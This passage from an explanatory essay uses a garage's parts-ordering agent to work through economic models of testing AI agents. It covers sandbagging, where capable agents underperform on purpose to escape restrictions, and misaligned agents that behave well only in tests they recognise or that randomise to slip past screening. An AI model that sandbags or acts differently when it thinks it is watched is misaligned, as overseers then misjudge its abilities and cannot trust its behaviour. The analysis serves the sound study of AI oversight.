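A provider or customer may also want to know how capable an agent is before deciding how much to trust it. AI developers commonly test a model's abilities and place tighter restrictions on more dangerous models. This may give a capable model a reason to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

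Their analysis rests on the fact that an agent can deliberately fail a hard test but cannot pass one without the ability to solve its problems. A tester therefore needs to worry only about agents that are more capable than they seem.

Suppose the garage tests an agent that orders parts, and uses the score to set the agent's spending limit. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything up to $1,000, and only the agent knows it. The agent prefers to spend a fixed amount more. A weak agent can handle orders of up to $600, and a strong one can handle any order. In the model, the garage's loss grows with the square of the agent's error, so large errors matter most.

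If a strong agent overspends by $100, its best limit is $900, because the limit affects only orders for which the right amount is above $800, and the right amount for those orders averages $900. By the same reasoning, the best limit for an agent that overspends by $500 is $500. The garage's problem depends on whether strong agents overspend more than weak ones.

| | Weak agent overspends by | Best limit for the weak agent | Strong agent overspends by | Best limit for the strong agent |
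|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agents are better aligned | $300 | $600 | $100 | $900 |
| Strong agents are worse aligned | $100 | $600 | $500 | $500 |

When strong agents are better aligned, the garage can set the best limit for each agent, doing as well as if it had known everything about both. A strong agent gets a $900 limit if it shows what it can do on a test, but would get only $600 if it pretended to be weak. A weak agent would also like the $900 limit but cannot pass the test.

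The same approach fails when strong agents are worse aligned, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. A strong agent that does its best on the test gets a limit of $500, so it does badly on purpose to get $600. The garage cannot prevent this by adjusting the limits, because any rule that gives strong agents a lower limit gives them a reason to look weak. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, the garage's best choice is to give both a $600 limit, which it could have done without a test.

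Bergemann and colleagues assume only that a model's choices are coherent enough to describe as if it were pursuing something, and that rewards can influence those choices. They do not assume that the model has feelings or conscious wishes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason for caution about the second assumption, since their models made coherent choices but did not work harder for the outcomes they had chosen. The sandbagging experiments suggest that rewards can influence a model's choices, so the effect may depend on the task and on what the model stands to gain.

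If the payment system enforces the spending limit, even an agent that ignores every incentive cannot spend more than $600. Only the agent's honesty during the test depends on how it responds to rewards. The assumption that abilities cannot be faked may not hold either, because an agent that can cheat on the test may score higher than its abilities justify.

### Tests that look like real work

Testing can be useful even when the tester cannot penalise the agent, provided the agent cannot tell a test from the real task. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who does not know whether an AI agent shares her goals. She can run copies of the agent on simulated tasks and erase its memory between them, which she could not do with a mechanic.

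Suppose the garage gives the agent some simulated orders and uses it for a real one only if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned agent gains 1 point if it misbehaves on the real order, loses 1 if it behaves well, and gets nothing if the garage never gives it a real order. If it could recognise the tests, they would be worthless, because it would pass them all and then misbehave on the real order.

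An agent that cannot recognise them has to behave in the same way every time, though it can act at random. Let p be its chance of behaving well on any one order, and N the number of tests. It reaches the real order with a probability of p^N, so its average score is

p^N × (1 − 2p).

This is highest when p = N/(2(N + 1)).

| Tests | Chance that the agent behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test |
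|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.08% |

With nine tests, fewer than one in 1,000 misaligned agents reaches the real order, while an agent that shares the garage's goals always does. The misaligned agents that reach it behave well almost half of the time, whereas without tests they never would. Chen and colleagues call the first effect screening and the second disciplining.

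A misaligned agent with more to gain is easier to discipline. If misbehaving on the real order were worth 4 points instead of 1, the agent would be willing to behave well up to 80 per cent of the time to get the work. The garage might then prefer to use it despite its misalignment. But to get this much good behaviour, the garage must commit in advance to a rule for when it will use the agent, a commitment that screening does not require.

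The garage could also leave the agent's memory intact and vary the number of tests at random. This works if the garage can commit to its plan. Otherwise the tests are useless, because the plan sometimes requires the garage to give the agent a real order when the agent might well misbehave. A garage free to change its mind would refuse, just as the car owner would skip an inspection once she believed her mechanic was honest.

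Chen and colleagues say that their principal cannot punish the agent but can refuse to use it, which works much like the threat of dismissal. The threat matters because the agent cares about what happens on the real order and understands that it may be in a test. An agent that cared only about its test score would behave well in every test, so the garage would learn nothing from the tests about how it would behave afterwards.

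It may be hard to hide tests from the agent. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished tests from real use well above chance. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the garage can still screen out misaligned agents that pick up imperfect clues about which tasks are tests, but it may need to run many more of them. Disguising the tests matters less if an AI model repeats habits from its training, because it will then misbehave in a test about as often as in real use.
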